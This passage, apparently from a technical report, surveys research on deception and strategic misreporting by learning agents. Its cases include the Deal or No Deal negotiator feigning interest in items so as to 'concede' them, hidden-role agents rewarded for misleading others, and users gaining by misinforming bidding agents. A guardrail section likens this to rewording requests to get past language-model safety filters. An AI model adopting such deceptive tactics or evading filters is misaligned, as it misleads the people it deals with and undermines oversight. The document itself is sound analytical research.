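In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) again studied unrelated robots bred individually. They measured how well blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, as robots became better at finding food. Crowding then favoured robots that gave off no light while they ate. From generation 22 on, the light predicted the food's direction less well than in a control experiment that forced robots to flash at random.

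The robots' blue light never stopped giving some information about where the food was. When the light is a good guide to food, a robot that shines while eating attracts a crowd, which puts it at a disadvantage. As the light becomes a poorer guide, other robots respond to it less, so shining does less harm. The pressure to hide the light therefore weakens before the hiding is complete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. To check whether random mutation was maintaining the signal, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. Robots then signalled a third less near the food, but more of them were there, and the information stayed about the same.

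National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* presented this result as deceit. It is concealment as this report uses the term, because the robots mostly stopped informing each other, and the light they still emitted remained a weak guide to the food. This weak link may also help explain why the 2007 robots kept approaching blue light, since following it may still have been slightly worthwhile, as buying is at a price of 0.4.

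### Whether exploration reaches the lie

A seller that has only two words to choose from will soon try both, including the false one. Other lies take several steps, such as asking for something worthless, holding out for it, and then giving it up in return for something valuable. If an agent took each of these three steps by chance 5% of the time, it would complete the sequence in about one of every 8,000 conversations.

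In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained negotiating agents with only 4,086 simulated conversations, and the agents still found this trick. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, so the agents didn't start from random behaviour. In these negotiations, two parties divided up books, hats and balls, and each had private values for the items that always added up to 10. The researchers then improved the agent with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for its final score, and with a planning step called *rollouts*, which generated ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each and sent the message with the highest expected score.

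Planning makes it easier for an agent to find unusual messages. Lewis and colleagues point out that a deceptive message is improbable under a model that imitates mostly honest people, but can earn a high reward. An agent that only imitates will rarely send such a message, but one that simulates the consequences of its candidate messages can choose it even if it comes up only once.

In one conversation, the agent valued two hats at 5 each and everything else at zero. It asked for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it offered to take only the hats. The partner agreed, and the agent scored 10 while the partner scored 6. The agent had pretended to want four books that were worthless to it so that it could later "concede" them.

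The researchers report "numerous cases" of this, but they give no count and don't compare the results with those of the agent that only imitated people, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the training for reward. The agent did misrepresent what it wanted, and it used planning to select messages for their effect on the partner, which comes close to deception. But nobody measured what the human partners believed about the agent's values, and some may have taken the opening demand for ordinary haggling.

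The agent trained with a fixed copy of the imitating agent, because the researchers had found that updating both sides made the language drift away from English. It therefore never met an opponent that learned from its tactics. The agent with both improvements scored 8.3 against the imitating agent's 4.2, and they reached a deal 94.4% of the time. Against people, it scored 4.6 to their 4.2, and only 57.2% of negotiations ended in a deal. It tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the copy, but people often walked away without a deal. What an agent learns against any fixed judge, including a scoring model trained on evaluators' ratings, may likewise work less well against others.

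Some agents don't learn to deceive even with far more practice. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game with six soldiers. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and one green soldier harvests wood. Blue and green soldiers can't see anyone else's team. The soldiers can't talk, so red can mislead blue only by how it moves and shoots.

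The researchers trained four sets of agents on the game's own rewards. In four more, they gave red a bonus for misleading others. The bonus depends on the ratio

ρ = (probability that a red player would take this action) / (average probability of the action over all teams, weighted by the observer's current beliefs).

By Bayes' rule, an action multiplies the observer's belief that the player is red by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive for actions that make the player look less red. Suppose blue thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red. If a red player would take some action 50% of the time and the others would take it 10% of the time, ρ is 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8, and the bonus is about −1. If a red player would take another action 10% of the time and the others would take it 30% of the time, ρ is about 0.38 and the bonus is about +1.

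With the bonus, red learned to hide its identity. Blue players gave an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true teams, compared with 0.707 when red had no bonus. A player that ignored its observations and just counted the teams would score 0.659, and Aitchison and colleagues conclude that blue did worse than if it had observed nothing. The evidence for this is weak because the two results overlap within their margins of error (0.08 and 0.07), and the counting score falls within both ranges.

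The bonus also raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21. Red loses 10 points when blue rescues the general and gains at least 5 otherwise, so blue must still have rescued the general in over 80% of games.

Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive to any useful degree, even though each run lasted 300 million interactions. Aitchison and colleagues offer two explanations: deception may be worth less to red than they expected, or an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. The experiment can't distinguish between them, but calculating the misreport gain could, at least in a game small enough to solve.

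The green player, who had no bonus in any run, became steadily more deceptive. The researchers suspect that red was pretending to be green, so green had to look like something else to avoid being shot by blue. This explanation fits the runs in which red had a bonus better than those in which it had none. If it is right, one agent's deception can give another agent a reason to deceive, even without a bonus. The designers did reward red for deceiving, so red's behavior shows that agents can learn to deceive when rewarded for it, but is little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted.

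### When the other side's learning is the weak point

An agent can also mislead a learner without sending it a message. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two players who each choose a quantity and see only their own resulting cost, which makes them *bandit* learners. Each player nudges its quantity at random, checks whether its cost rose or fell, and moves in the direction that lowers its cost. This works if the players' nudges are independent.

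Now suppose one player, the deceiver, gets a noisy signal of the other's nudge before it acts, and adds a multiple of that signal to its own quantity. Both players' changes then affect the victim's cost, but the victim attributes the whole effect to its own nudge. For example, suppose a nudge of 0.1 by itself raises the victim's cost by 0.1, and each increase of 0.1 by the deceiver raises it by 0.3. If the deceiver copies half of every nudge, the victim sees its cost rise by 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. It therefore estimates its marginal cost at two and a half times the true value and cuts its quantity too far.

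In the notation of Tang and colleagues, the victim estimates

(effect of its own quantity on its cost) + cΓ × (effect of the deceiver's quantity on its cost),

where c is how strongly the deceiver copies the signal and Γ is how closely the signal tracks the nudge. (With several quantities, Γ is a matrix.) The extra term doesn't shrink as the nudges get smaller. The two players therefore settle near a different point from the ordinary equilibrium, provided that c is small enough for learning to remain stable.

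In their numerical example, two players share two resources, and the deceiver receives a signal 75% of the time. The victim's use of the first resource falls from 0.67 to about 0.48, and its use of the second falls from 2 to about 1.44. This relieves congestion and lowers the deceiver's cost by about 1.15. Putting the same quantities into the victim's cost function shows that its cost rises by about 0.77.

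The victim ends up with a false estimate and the deceiver benefits from it, so this goes beyond withholding information. The deception lasts because the victim keeps assuming that the nudges are independent. But the deceiver made no false statement, and the researchers programmed the copying rather than having the deceiver learn it. The analysis shows what such a deceiver would gain and leaves open whether a learning agent would discover the method.

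The remedies are easy to apply if the victim knows about the leak. In simulations, the players returned to the ordinary equilibrium if the victim drew a new nudge after the leak or secretly reversed the sign of its nudge half the time. Delaying the deceiver's signal by one round had the same effect.

### Receivers that expect to be misled

A receiver can also learn to discount what it sees. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer whose choices give a seller clues about the buyer's preferences. Both agents have a recursive *theory of mind*, meaning each models the other's thinking, including what the other thinks about it. Both agents seek only reward.

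For example, a buyer that prefers apples to oranges might face a seller that will set tomorrow's prices after watching today's choice. If the seller assumes that choice shows what the buyer prefers, the buyer can pick an orange today and get cheaper apples tomorrow. A seller that models this reasoning stops treating the choice as evidence of preference.

Alon and colleagues found that buyers selectively distorted their signals and that suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or discard them. Alon (2022) writes in a summary of an earlier version, *A (dis-) information theory of revealed and unrevealed preferences*, that agents with a deeper theory of mind came to dismiss the other side's behaviour as "cheap-talk".

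The researchers measured the buyers' behaviour by *mutual information*, which is how much an observer who knows a buyer's strategy can learn about its preferences from its actions. If apples and oranges are equally likely to be the favourite, a buyer that always takes its favourite reveals one bit, while one that always takes an orange reveals nothing. A buyer that always takes the opposite of its favourite also reveals one bit, because a seller who knows this can work out the favourite from the choice. Lower mutual information shows that the buyer's actions tell the seller less, but deception also depends on what the seller believes. If a buyer that prefers apples takes an orange, it deceives a seller who assumes that buyers take their favourite, but not one who ignores the choice.

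Agents can also lose by being too sceptical. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents wrongly concluded that honest partners were trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. In the seller example, if the price is 0.6 and sellers pass off only a fifth of bad items as good, a buyer gains 0.23 on average from each claim it accepts. A buyer who assumes that every seller of a bad item lies will refuse every claim and miss this gain.

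## Checking whether users gain by misinforming their own agents

Under strategyproof rules, an honest bid is a best response in each auction. But this doesn't guarantee that users who bid through an agent do best by telling it their true value.

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) treat the users' choice of declarations as a game, called the *meta-game*. Each user declares a value, which may be false, to their own no-regret agent, and the agents then play each other for many rounds. A user's payoff is the average outcome over those rounds, measured using the user's true value.

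A user may have a reason to misreport their payoff to their own agent, even though the agent tries to maximise whatever payoff they describe. A no-regret agent takes the rivals' actions as given, without accounting for how they will adapt to its own. A user who understands this can use a false declaration to influence what the rivals' agents learn.

Kolumbus and Nisan illustrate this with two competing firms. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus total output. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each agent learns to produce 1/6, the price is 2/3 and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If the first firm instead declares a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8 and the price falls to 5/8. Based on its true cost, the first firm then earns 1/32, or about 0.031.

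If the rival's output stayed at 1/8, the firm would earn even more by producing 3/16. An honestly informed agent would move to that quantity, but the rival's agent would then expand its output again. The false cost prevents this by keeping the firm's output above 3/16. If both firms misreport, the meta-game settles at declared costs of 2/5 and each firm earns only 0.02, less than if both had reported honestly.

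A user can gain by misinforming their own agent even if their best action is the same whatever the rival does. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens when the user would do better by committing to a different action and letting the rival respond, and the agent accepts a wide enough range of declarations.

### Second-price auctions

In their auction paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found the same problem in second-price auctions, even though these are strategyproof. Suppose two users with values of 1 and 0.5 declare them honestly. Their agents use multiplicative weights with the same learning rate, and neither may bid above its declared value. Learning then goes as follows.

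1. At first, each agent is equally likely to make any bid in its range. The agent with the value of 0.5 sometimes wins, and higher bids win more often, so its weights shift slightly towards the top of its range.
2. Whenever this agent bids 0.5, the other agent observes that any lower bid would have lost and any higher bid would have earned 0.5. It therefore learns to bid above 0.5, and soon almost never bids less.
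3. The agent with the value of 0.5 now loses every auction. All its possible bids earn zero, so its weights stop changing.
4. The winning agent earns the same from every bid above 0.5, so it keeps spreading its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1.

The second step can't stall because the losing agent's probability of bidding 0.5 never falls below its starting level, which is about 2% with 51 possible bids. This holds because a bid of 0.5 never earns that agent less than any other bid.

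The losing agent ends up with bids spread between 0 and 0.5. An even spread would average 0.25, and the early wins raise this to about 0.27. The winner therefore pays about 0.27 per auction, instead of the 0.5 it would pay under truthful bidding. In simulations of 50,000 auctions, the average price was 0.271 with multiplicative weights, 0.270 with Hedge, and 0.26 and 0.256 with two versions of follow the perturbed leader, another no-regret method. The losing agent has no long-run regret, because no bid within its range would have won.

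Suppose a user with a value of 0.4 faces a rival who has declared 0.5. If the user declares 0.4, the user's agent loses every auction in the long run and earns nothing. If the user declares 1, the agents behave as in the example above. The user then wins at an average price of 0.27 and earns about 0.13 per auction, even though the rival values the item more.

The ordinary misreport calculation would miss this gain. When both users are honest, the rival's agent learns to bid between 0.4 and 0.5. A user with a value of 0.4 can't win at a profit against those bids, so the calculation gives a gain of zero. The profit of 0.13 arises only because the false declaration changes what the rival's agent learns. To find it, a designer has to retrain every agent for each possible declaration, then calculate the user's profit using their true value. Kolumbus and Nisan did this for the user with a value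 of 0.4 and found that, among declarations well above 0.5, the user earned more by declaring a higher value. An agent with a very high declared value rarely bids below 0.5, so the rival's agent has fewer early wins to learn from.

If a user declares a very high value, the price is close to half the rival's declared value. The user therefore gains by exaggerating as long as the rival declares somewhat less than twice the user's true value. If the user's true value is 0.4, the rival must declare somewhat less than 0.8. If the rival exaggerates too, the user may win at a loss. The meta-game has many equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan find no natural way to predict which one users would reach or how much revenue the auctioneer would earn.

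The outcome also depends on how fast the two agents learn. The winning agent, with learning rate η, takes on the order of 1/η rounds to give up losing bids, and the losing agent learns only from those rounds. The losing agent's weights therefore shift by an amount that depends on λ/η, where λ is its own learning rate. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the losing agent converges to truthful bids if it learns so much faster than the winner that λ/η grows without limit as the number of rounds grows. If it learns no faster than the winner, it keeps underbidding on average. Making the loser learn faster is hard to use as a remedy, because a designer who sets the learning rates in advance doesn't know which agent will lose.

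Both papers assume that values stay fixed throughout the series. If values change enough from round to round, the usual loser sometimes has the higher value, so it keeps learning. Aggarwal and colleagues consider the stability of the bidders' ranking the main factor. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses in real advertising auctions, which have many bidders with varying values, but they doubt that one can assume the losses are small.

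### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the agent with the higher declared value has a reason to bid less. But if it bids below 0.5, an agent with a declared value of 0.5 can outbid it slightly and still profit. The losing agent therefore keeps getting information, and its bids push the price to about 0.5.

The users are then in something close to a second-price auction between their declarations. The user with the higher declaration wins and pays roughly the lower declaration. The table shows approximate long-run payoffs per auction for the user whose true value is 0.4 when the rival declares 0.5.

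| Declared value | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

The theorem behind this result requires both agents to be mean-based. The no-regret property isn't enough, as the earlier example of two agents bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 in step shows. When both agents bid 0, the tie earns each of them 0.5 on average, while a bid of 0.01 would earn 0.99. In the other rounds, a bid of 0.01 would earn at least as much as a bid of 0. Its total payoff therefore grows faster by about 0.12 per round, and a mean-based agent would stop bidding 0. Agents can maintain the pattern only if someone designs them to follow it.

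The theorem also assumes that the long-run frequencies of the bids converge. Kolumbus and Nisan did not prove that they do, but they conjecture from simulations that the theorem holds for multiplicative weights without this assumption. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Deng and others that provides convergence guarantees for first-price auctions with fixed values.

Honest declarations are no longer best once a first-price auction sells two advertising slots. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a top slot that brings twice as many clicks as the bottom one, and two users who each value a click at 1. In equilibrium, one user declares as high a value as possible and the other declares about 0.54. The auctioneer gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% under honest declarations, and the users keep the rest. Each user would rather be the one who declares the high value, but both lose money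 if both do so. This analysis relies on an unproven formula for the agents' bids that fits the simulations closely.

### Within-range regret

Dube offers a way to calculate the gain from misinforming an agent when the rivals' behaviour is fixed. Let π(t) be the bid the agent makes when its user declares t, and let U(b, t) be the expected payoff from bid b for a user whose true value is t. A bid is *reachable* if some declaration produces it. The agent's *within-range regret* is

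W(t) = max over reachable b of U(b, t) − U(π(t), t).

The user's misreport gain is

G(t) = max over declarations t′ of U(π(t′), t) − U(π(t), t).

Dube's identity is G(t) = W(t). It holds because the reachable bids are exactly those that some declaration produces, so both formulas take the best payoff over the same set of bids and subtract the same honest payoff. Honesty is therefore best exactly when the agent responds to an honest declaration with the best bid it can reach.

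A low within-range regret doesn't mean the agent bids well. An agent that always bids 5 has no within-range regret, because its user can't change the bid by lying. Ordinary regret, which compares the agent's bid with all possible bids, can therefore be much larger. In 60,000 random games with randomly restricted agents, Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret 58% of the time. Within-range regret averaged 1.17, and ordinary regret averaged 1.64.

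The identity explains why a simpler agent reverses the ranking of the two auctions. If the agent bids whatever value its user declares, the user can produce any bid and is effectively bidding directly. The user then does best to declare honestly in a second-price auction and to understate in a first-price auction, like the bidder in the earlier first-price calculation.

| Agent | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
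|---|---|---|
| Bids the declared value | Honesty is best | Understating pays |
| Learns by multiplicative weights, fixed values | Overstating can pay | Honesty is best |

A designer therefore can't tell from the auction rules alone whether users will be honest with their agents.

Dube describes the reversal found by Kolumbus and Nisan as an instance of his identity. But his proof holds the rivals' agents fixed, and in that case the user with a value of 0.4 has nothing to gain. The identity covers the reversal only if a "bid" means a whole run of learning, including the rival's response. This version is true by the same argument, but the designer still has to do the reruns to find the number. Dube claims little novelty for the identity and sees its value in separating how well an agent plays from how well it translates an honest declaration into action.

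### What a limit on the agent does to honesty

Platforms often restrict what an agent may do, for example by capping its bids. Dube calls such a restriction a *guardrail* and shows that it can give users a new reason to lie.

Suppose a user has a value of 100, the best bid is half the value, and a guardrail limits the agent to 40% of the declared value. If the user declares 100, the agent bids 40. If the user declares 125, the agent bids 50, the best bid for the user's true value. The user therefore has a reason to inflate the declaration by 25%, and the agent then bids the same amount as it would have with an honest declaration and no guardrail. Against a rival bid spread evenly between 0 and 300, the lie raises the user's expected payoff from 8 to 8.33.

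Assume that one reachable bid is strictly best for the user before the guardrail applies. Dube proves that no guardrail can have all three of these properties:

- It is *binding*, meaning that the honest declaration no longer produces that best bid.
- It is *truthful*, meaning that the user gains nothing by misreporting.
- It is *capability-preserving*, meaning that some declaration still produces the best bid.

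If the best bid remains reachable and lying gains nothing, the honest declaration must earn as much as the best bid. Only one bid earns that much, so the honest declaration must produce that bid, and the guardrail isn't binding.

When the cap is 40% of the declared value, users can gain by lying to their agents. A fixed cap of 40 removes that incentive, but it also prevents the agent from placing higher bids that would earn the user more. A user with a value of 200 would like to bid 100 and earn 33.3, but the agent bids at most 40 whatever the user declares. Honesty is therefore a best response, and the user earns 21.3. In general, the gap between the best payoff without the guardrail and the honest payoff with it is the sum of what the user can recover by lying and what no declaration can recover.

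If the agent picks the best bid among those allowed, the user has no reason to lie. A filter that changes the agent's chosen bid afterwards can give the user a reason. Dube extends this to the safety training of language models. If a filter blocks a useful answer but a reworded request still gets it, the user gains by describing the request less honestly. This is an analogy, since he didn't measure any model's safety rules. A safety rule may also be meant to withhold some answers.

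A guardrail that looks harmless for each user can also hurt them jointly. In one of Dube's examples, two players earn 4 each if both cooperate. A player who cooperates when the other doesn't earns nothing, while a player who acts alone earns 3 either way. If the other player is equally likely to do either, cooperating earns 2 on average, so acting alone is better. A guardrail that removes cooperation leaves that best response intact but lowers the players' highest possible total from 8 to 6.

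### The test on language models

Dube tested the prediction in July 2026 on the 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI used in the first-price test described earlier. He applied his own cap to the models' bids without their knowledge. The cap left bids up to 40 unchanged and shrank any amount above 40 to 40% of its size. He then calculated the best declaration for users with five different true values.

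When a user with a value of 200 declared it honestly, most models bid 100, which the cap reduced to 64, for an expected payoff of 29.0. When the user falsely declared 375, those models bid 188, which the cap reduced to about 99, and the expected payoff rose by 4.3 to 33.3.

Exaggerating their value raised users' payoffs with all 25 models. The average gain ranged from 2.2 to 5.8, and the best declaration averaged 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value. The best possible payoff averages 37.5 over the five values, so the largest gains were about 15% of it. The gain was exactly 5.79 for each of the seventeen models that always bid half the declared value, because that rule and the cap together determine it. The experiment therefore shows that this cap would distort users' declarations, but it provides little evidence about whether existing guardrails do. The paper is also a preprint by a single author.

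The variations are more informative. Dube ran five of the models in a second-price auction. Honesty would have been best there without the cap, but the best declaration was still 1.54 times the true value on average. He also let the same five models choose among a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the declared value. Four chose half, so their users had nothing to gain by lying. GPT-4o usually chose three quarters, so its users would have done better by understating.

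Telling the models the formula for the cap worked less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected, which raised the gain from lying to between 9 and 14. A fixed cap of 40 removed the gain on all 25 models but cost the user 16.2 on average.

A test like this has to be repeated when the model changes. Dube notes that a provider can update a model without notice, so earlier measurements may no longer apply.

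### Changing the bidding algorithm

Users can gain by misreporting to mean-based agents even in first-price auctions if conditions change. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) gives an example in which the lowest winning bid is 1/4 for the first half of the auctions and 1/8 for the second half. The agent can bid 0, 1/8 or 1/4.

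Suppose the user's value is 0.8 in every auction. A bid of 1/4 earns 0.55 each time. In the second half a bid of 1/8 would earn 0.675, but it earned nothing in the first half, and its total never catches up. A mean-based agent therefore keeps paying 1/4 to the end. If the user declares 0.26 instead, the agent credits the bid of 1/4 with only 0.01 per auction. The bid of 1/8 then overtakes it after a further 4% of the auctions. The lie raises the user's average payoff from 0.55 to about 0.61. The honest declaration leaves the agent too attached to a bid that used to do well. (The result of Kolumbus and Nisan doesn't cover this case, because their model has no minimum price that drops partway through.)

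The algorithm from Kumar and colleagues avoids this with a form of gradient ascent. For each possible bid, it keeps a threshold, which is the value above which the agent bids at least that much. After each auction it observes the lowest bid that would have won, then makes two changes:

- It raises the threshold of every higher bid by a small fixed step, since those bids would have overpaid.
- It lowers the threshold of the lowest winning bid, in proportion to the distance between that threshold and the bid.

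It then adjusts the thresholds if necessary to keep them in order and prevent bids above the declared value. All values share the same thresholds, so whatever the agent learns about the price applies to every value. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.001, the threshold for a bid of 1/4 rises by 0.000125 per auction after the price drops. The threshold passes 0.8 after about 4,400 auctions, and from then on the honest user pays 1/8.

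Kumar and colleagues prove that a user can gain at most 8K√(fT) in total over T auctions by misreporting, where K is the number of possible bids above zero and f is an upper limit on how concentrated the user's values are. The limit on the average gain per auction therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (f = 1) and K is 2, the limit is 0.016 per auction over a million auctions. With 100 possible bids above zero, it is 0.8, which is almost no guarantee when values are at most 1. That limit falls to 0.008 over ten billion auctions, although the actual gain may be far smaller than these limits.

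The algorithm loses little performance by being robust. Its regret is of order √T, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order in these auctions. An earlier robust method, by Mark Braverman and others in 2018, had regret of order T^(7/8). Ignoring constants, when T is a million auctions, that is a regret of about 178,000, compared with 1,000 for the new algorithm. The new algorithm also prevents a seller from gaining much by varying the minimum price.

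The guarantee's main drawback is its assumptions. It applies to first-price auctions in which the user's values are independent from round to round and the agent always learns the lowest winning bid. It also assumes the same sequence of competing bids whether the user's declarations are honest or false, so a user who lies to change what the rivals' agents learn could gain more than the limit.

### Changing the auction

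Aggarwal and colleagues instead change the auction so that the losing agent keeps learning. In their auctions, the truthful bid earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. A second-price auction lacks this property because many false bids earn as much as the truthful one, but randomness can provide it.

For example, the auctioneer could sometimes pick a bidder at random and offer the item at a random price between 0 and 1, selling only if the bid is at least that high. A bidder with value v who bids b then expects to earn vb − b²/2, which is highest at b = v. A bidder with a value of 0.5 earns 0.125 on average from a truthful bid and 0.105 from a bid of 0.3. This gives even an agent that always loses the ordinary auctions a reason to raise its bid.

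Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based agents converge to truthful bids when the auctioneer mixes random rounds of a strictly truthful auction into an ordinary one. The share of random rounds can shrink towards zero as the series gets longer. Each agent ends up bidding the value its user declared, whatever the other users declare, so a rival agent no longer learns to underbid when a user declares a false value. The user's gain from lying also shrinks towards zero.

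Random rounds reduce revenue because the item may go to the bidder with the lower value or stay unsold. With truthful bids from users whose values are 1 and 0.5, the random offer brings in about 0.31 on average, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction. Using fewer random rounds reduces the loss in each period but delays truthful bidding. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, when agents use the usual learning rate of about 1/√T, an auctioneer who keeps the same truthful auction throughout must lose total revenue of order T^(3/4) in the worst case, relative to a second-price auction with truthful bids.

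The auctioneer can reduce the loss to order √T by changing the rules once. It runs a strictly truthful auction until the agents have learned to bid truthfully, then switches to a second-price auction. The auctioneer has to fix the time of the switch in advance, because users or agents could otherwise gain by influencing the timing. By comparison, an ordinary second-price auction between the agents with values of 1 and 0.5 loses about 0.23 per round, or 230,000 over a million rounds.

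The learning phase can still be long. Suppose the agents use a learning rate of 0.001 over a million auctions. If the auctioneer makes random offers in 1% of them, a losing agent learns so little from these offers that it remains about 90% as likely to bid 0.3 as 0.5. Reducing this ratio below 1% takes about 500,000 auctions, half the total, even if every one is a random offer. With a learning rate of 0.0001 over 100 million auctions, the same reduction takes about 5 million auctions, or 5% of the total. A better-designed random auction could be faster, but this repair is most attractive for long series in which the same users keep roughly the same values.

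## Checking a mechanism that learns from the reports it receives

Aggarwal and colleagues had the auctioneer fix the date of its rule change in advance, so nobody could gain by influencing it. Many other mechanisms adjust their rules to what participants report. For instance, sellers cut prices when buyers refuse an offer, and developers train language models on people's ratings. A report in such a mechanism affects later rounds as well as the current one, so a rule that is strategyproof within each round can still reward lying across rounds.

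### Refusing today to pay less tomorrow

Suppose a seller posts a price and a buyer accepts or refuses. In a single round, the buyer does best to accept whenever it values the item above the price. But now suppose the buyer values the item at 0.8 and the price is 0.6 for the first 10 rounds. The seller lowers the price to 0.2 for the next 90 rounds if the buyer refuses, and keeps it at 0.6 if the buyer accepts.

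An honest buyer earns 0.2 in each of 100 rounds, or 20 in total. A buyer that refuses for the first 10 rounds earns nothing in them and then 0.6 in each of the other 90, or 54 in total. The misreport gain over the series is 34, even though the buyer gives up 0.2 in each round it refuses. The seller's revenue falls from 60 to 18.

The lie pays only if the buyer is patient enough. If the buyer values a payoff one round later at γ times the same payoff now, refusing is better when

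0.6(γ¹⁰ − γ¹⁰⁰) > 0.2(1 − γ¹⁰⁰).

Near the solution γ¹⁰⁰ is almost zero, so the condition is roughly γ¹⁰ > 1/3, which means that γ must exceed about 0.896.

| Discount factor γ | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | **54** |
| 0.95 | 3.98 | **7.11** |
| 0.896 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 0.85 | **1.33** | 0.79 |

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising, where many auctions attract only one bidder. In a second-price auction, a lone bidder either pays the seller's minimum price or gets nothing, so the auction amounts to a posted price. The seller's revenue therefore depends on that minimum, which the seller may learn to set from the same buyer's earlier responses.

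A no-regret learning algorithm doesn't protect the seller from a deceptive buyer. Suppose the buyer in the example accepts only prices up to 0.2. The best fixed price against this buyer is 0.2, which would have earned 20 over 100 rounds. The seller earned 18, so its regret is only 2. But a fixed price of 0.8 would have earned 80 from an honest buyer. The seller's shortfall from that amount, which Amin and colleagues call *strategic regret*, is 62. They also point out that the smaller a learner's ordinary regret, the faster a deceptive buyer can drive its price down.

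### How much a seller can learn from a strategic buyer

Strategic regret depends on the buyer's *horizon*, T_γ, which Amin and colleagues define as the sum of the buyer's discount weights over all T rounds. In a long series, T_γ is about 10 rounds if γ is 0.9 and about 1,000 if γ is 0.999.

Their first algorithm, Monotone, is for a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by √T/(1 + √T) after each refusal, and never raises it. When T is 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. An honest buyer with a value of 0.8 would refuse 23 times and then pay about 0.795. If γ is 0.9, the buyer's best strategy is to refuse 32 times and then pay about 0.73. The seller earns about 7,250, against a benchmark of 8,000. But if γ is 0.999, the buyer refuses 263 times and then pays 0.073, and the seller earns about 710.

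Amin and colleagues prove that Monotone's strategic regret over T rounds is at most of order T_γ√T, where T_γ is the buyer's horizon. The bound on the seller's average loss per round therefore tends to zero only if T_γ grows more slowly than √T.

The second algorithm, Phased, allows the buyer's value to vary randomly from round to round. It runs in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller tests every price on its list for a set number of rounds, then spends the rest of the phase charging the price that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie in these later rounds, because its answers don't affect any future price. Lying in the test rounds can lower the price, but the buyer has to give up profitable purchases to do it.

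Longer testing therefore makes lying cost the buyer more and also improves the seller's estimates. In the opening example, the buyer loses 2 by refusing during the ten test rounds and gains 36 afterwards. To deter a buyer that doesn't discount, the seller would have to test for at least 67 of the 100 rounds, which would leave little time to use what it had learned.

If there are T rounds and the horizon is T^c, Phased has regret of order T^√c, ignoring logarithms. With a million rounds and a horizon of about 32, c is ¼ and the regret is of order 1,000. The figure for Monotone is about 32,000, although that bound is for a fixed value. Both figures leave out constants.

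Amin and colleagues prove that every seller algorithm has strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount, the horizon T_γ equals the number of rounds, T, so the seller's loss grows in proportion to T. The proof resembles the revelation principle. Averaging each buyer type's prices and purchases over the series gives a one-shot mechanism in which honesty is best, and no such mechanism can collect nearly the full value from every type of buyer.

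These results assume that the seller announces its algorithm and the buyer works out the best response, but a learning agent may do worse. A no-regret buyer that takes the prices as given finds that accepting a price of 0.6 earns it more than refusing. A Q-learner that gives enough weight to future reward could discover that refusing earns it more, if it explores long enough to see the price fall. A designer therefore needs to know how much weight the buyers' agents give to later rounds. People already behave strategically in such markets. A 2007 study by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky, cited by Amin and colleagues, found that strategic bidding in search advertising reduced the seller's revenue.

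A seller can remove the incentive by setting each buyer's price using only other buyers' responses, so that a buyer can't lower its own future price by refusing. This requires enough similar buyers, which a seller with one bidder per auction may not have. Even with several bidders, they can manipulate the minimum price if the seller learns it from their own past bids. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) singles out minimum prices in second-price auctions as an example of such manipulation by strategic bidders. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) gives simple strategies for several buyers who all know the seller will first explore and then exploit what it learned.

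### Answering as if one's payoffs were different

A seller that announces its pricing algorithm and then faces a buyer is playing a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. To choose well, the leader has to know how the follower will respond. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs may try to learn them from the follower's responses, but the follower can then respond as if it had different payoffs.

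*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) gives a small example. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

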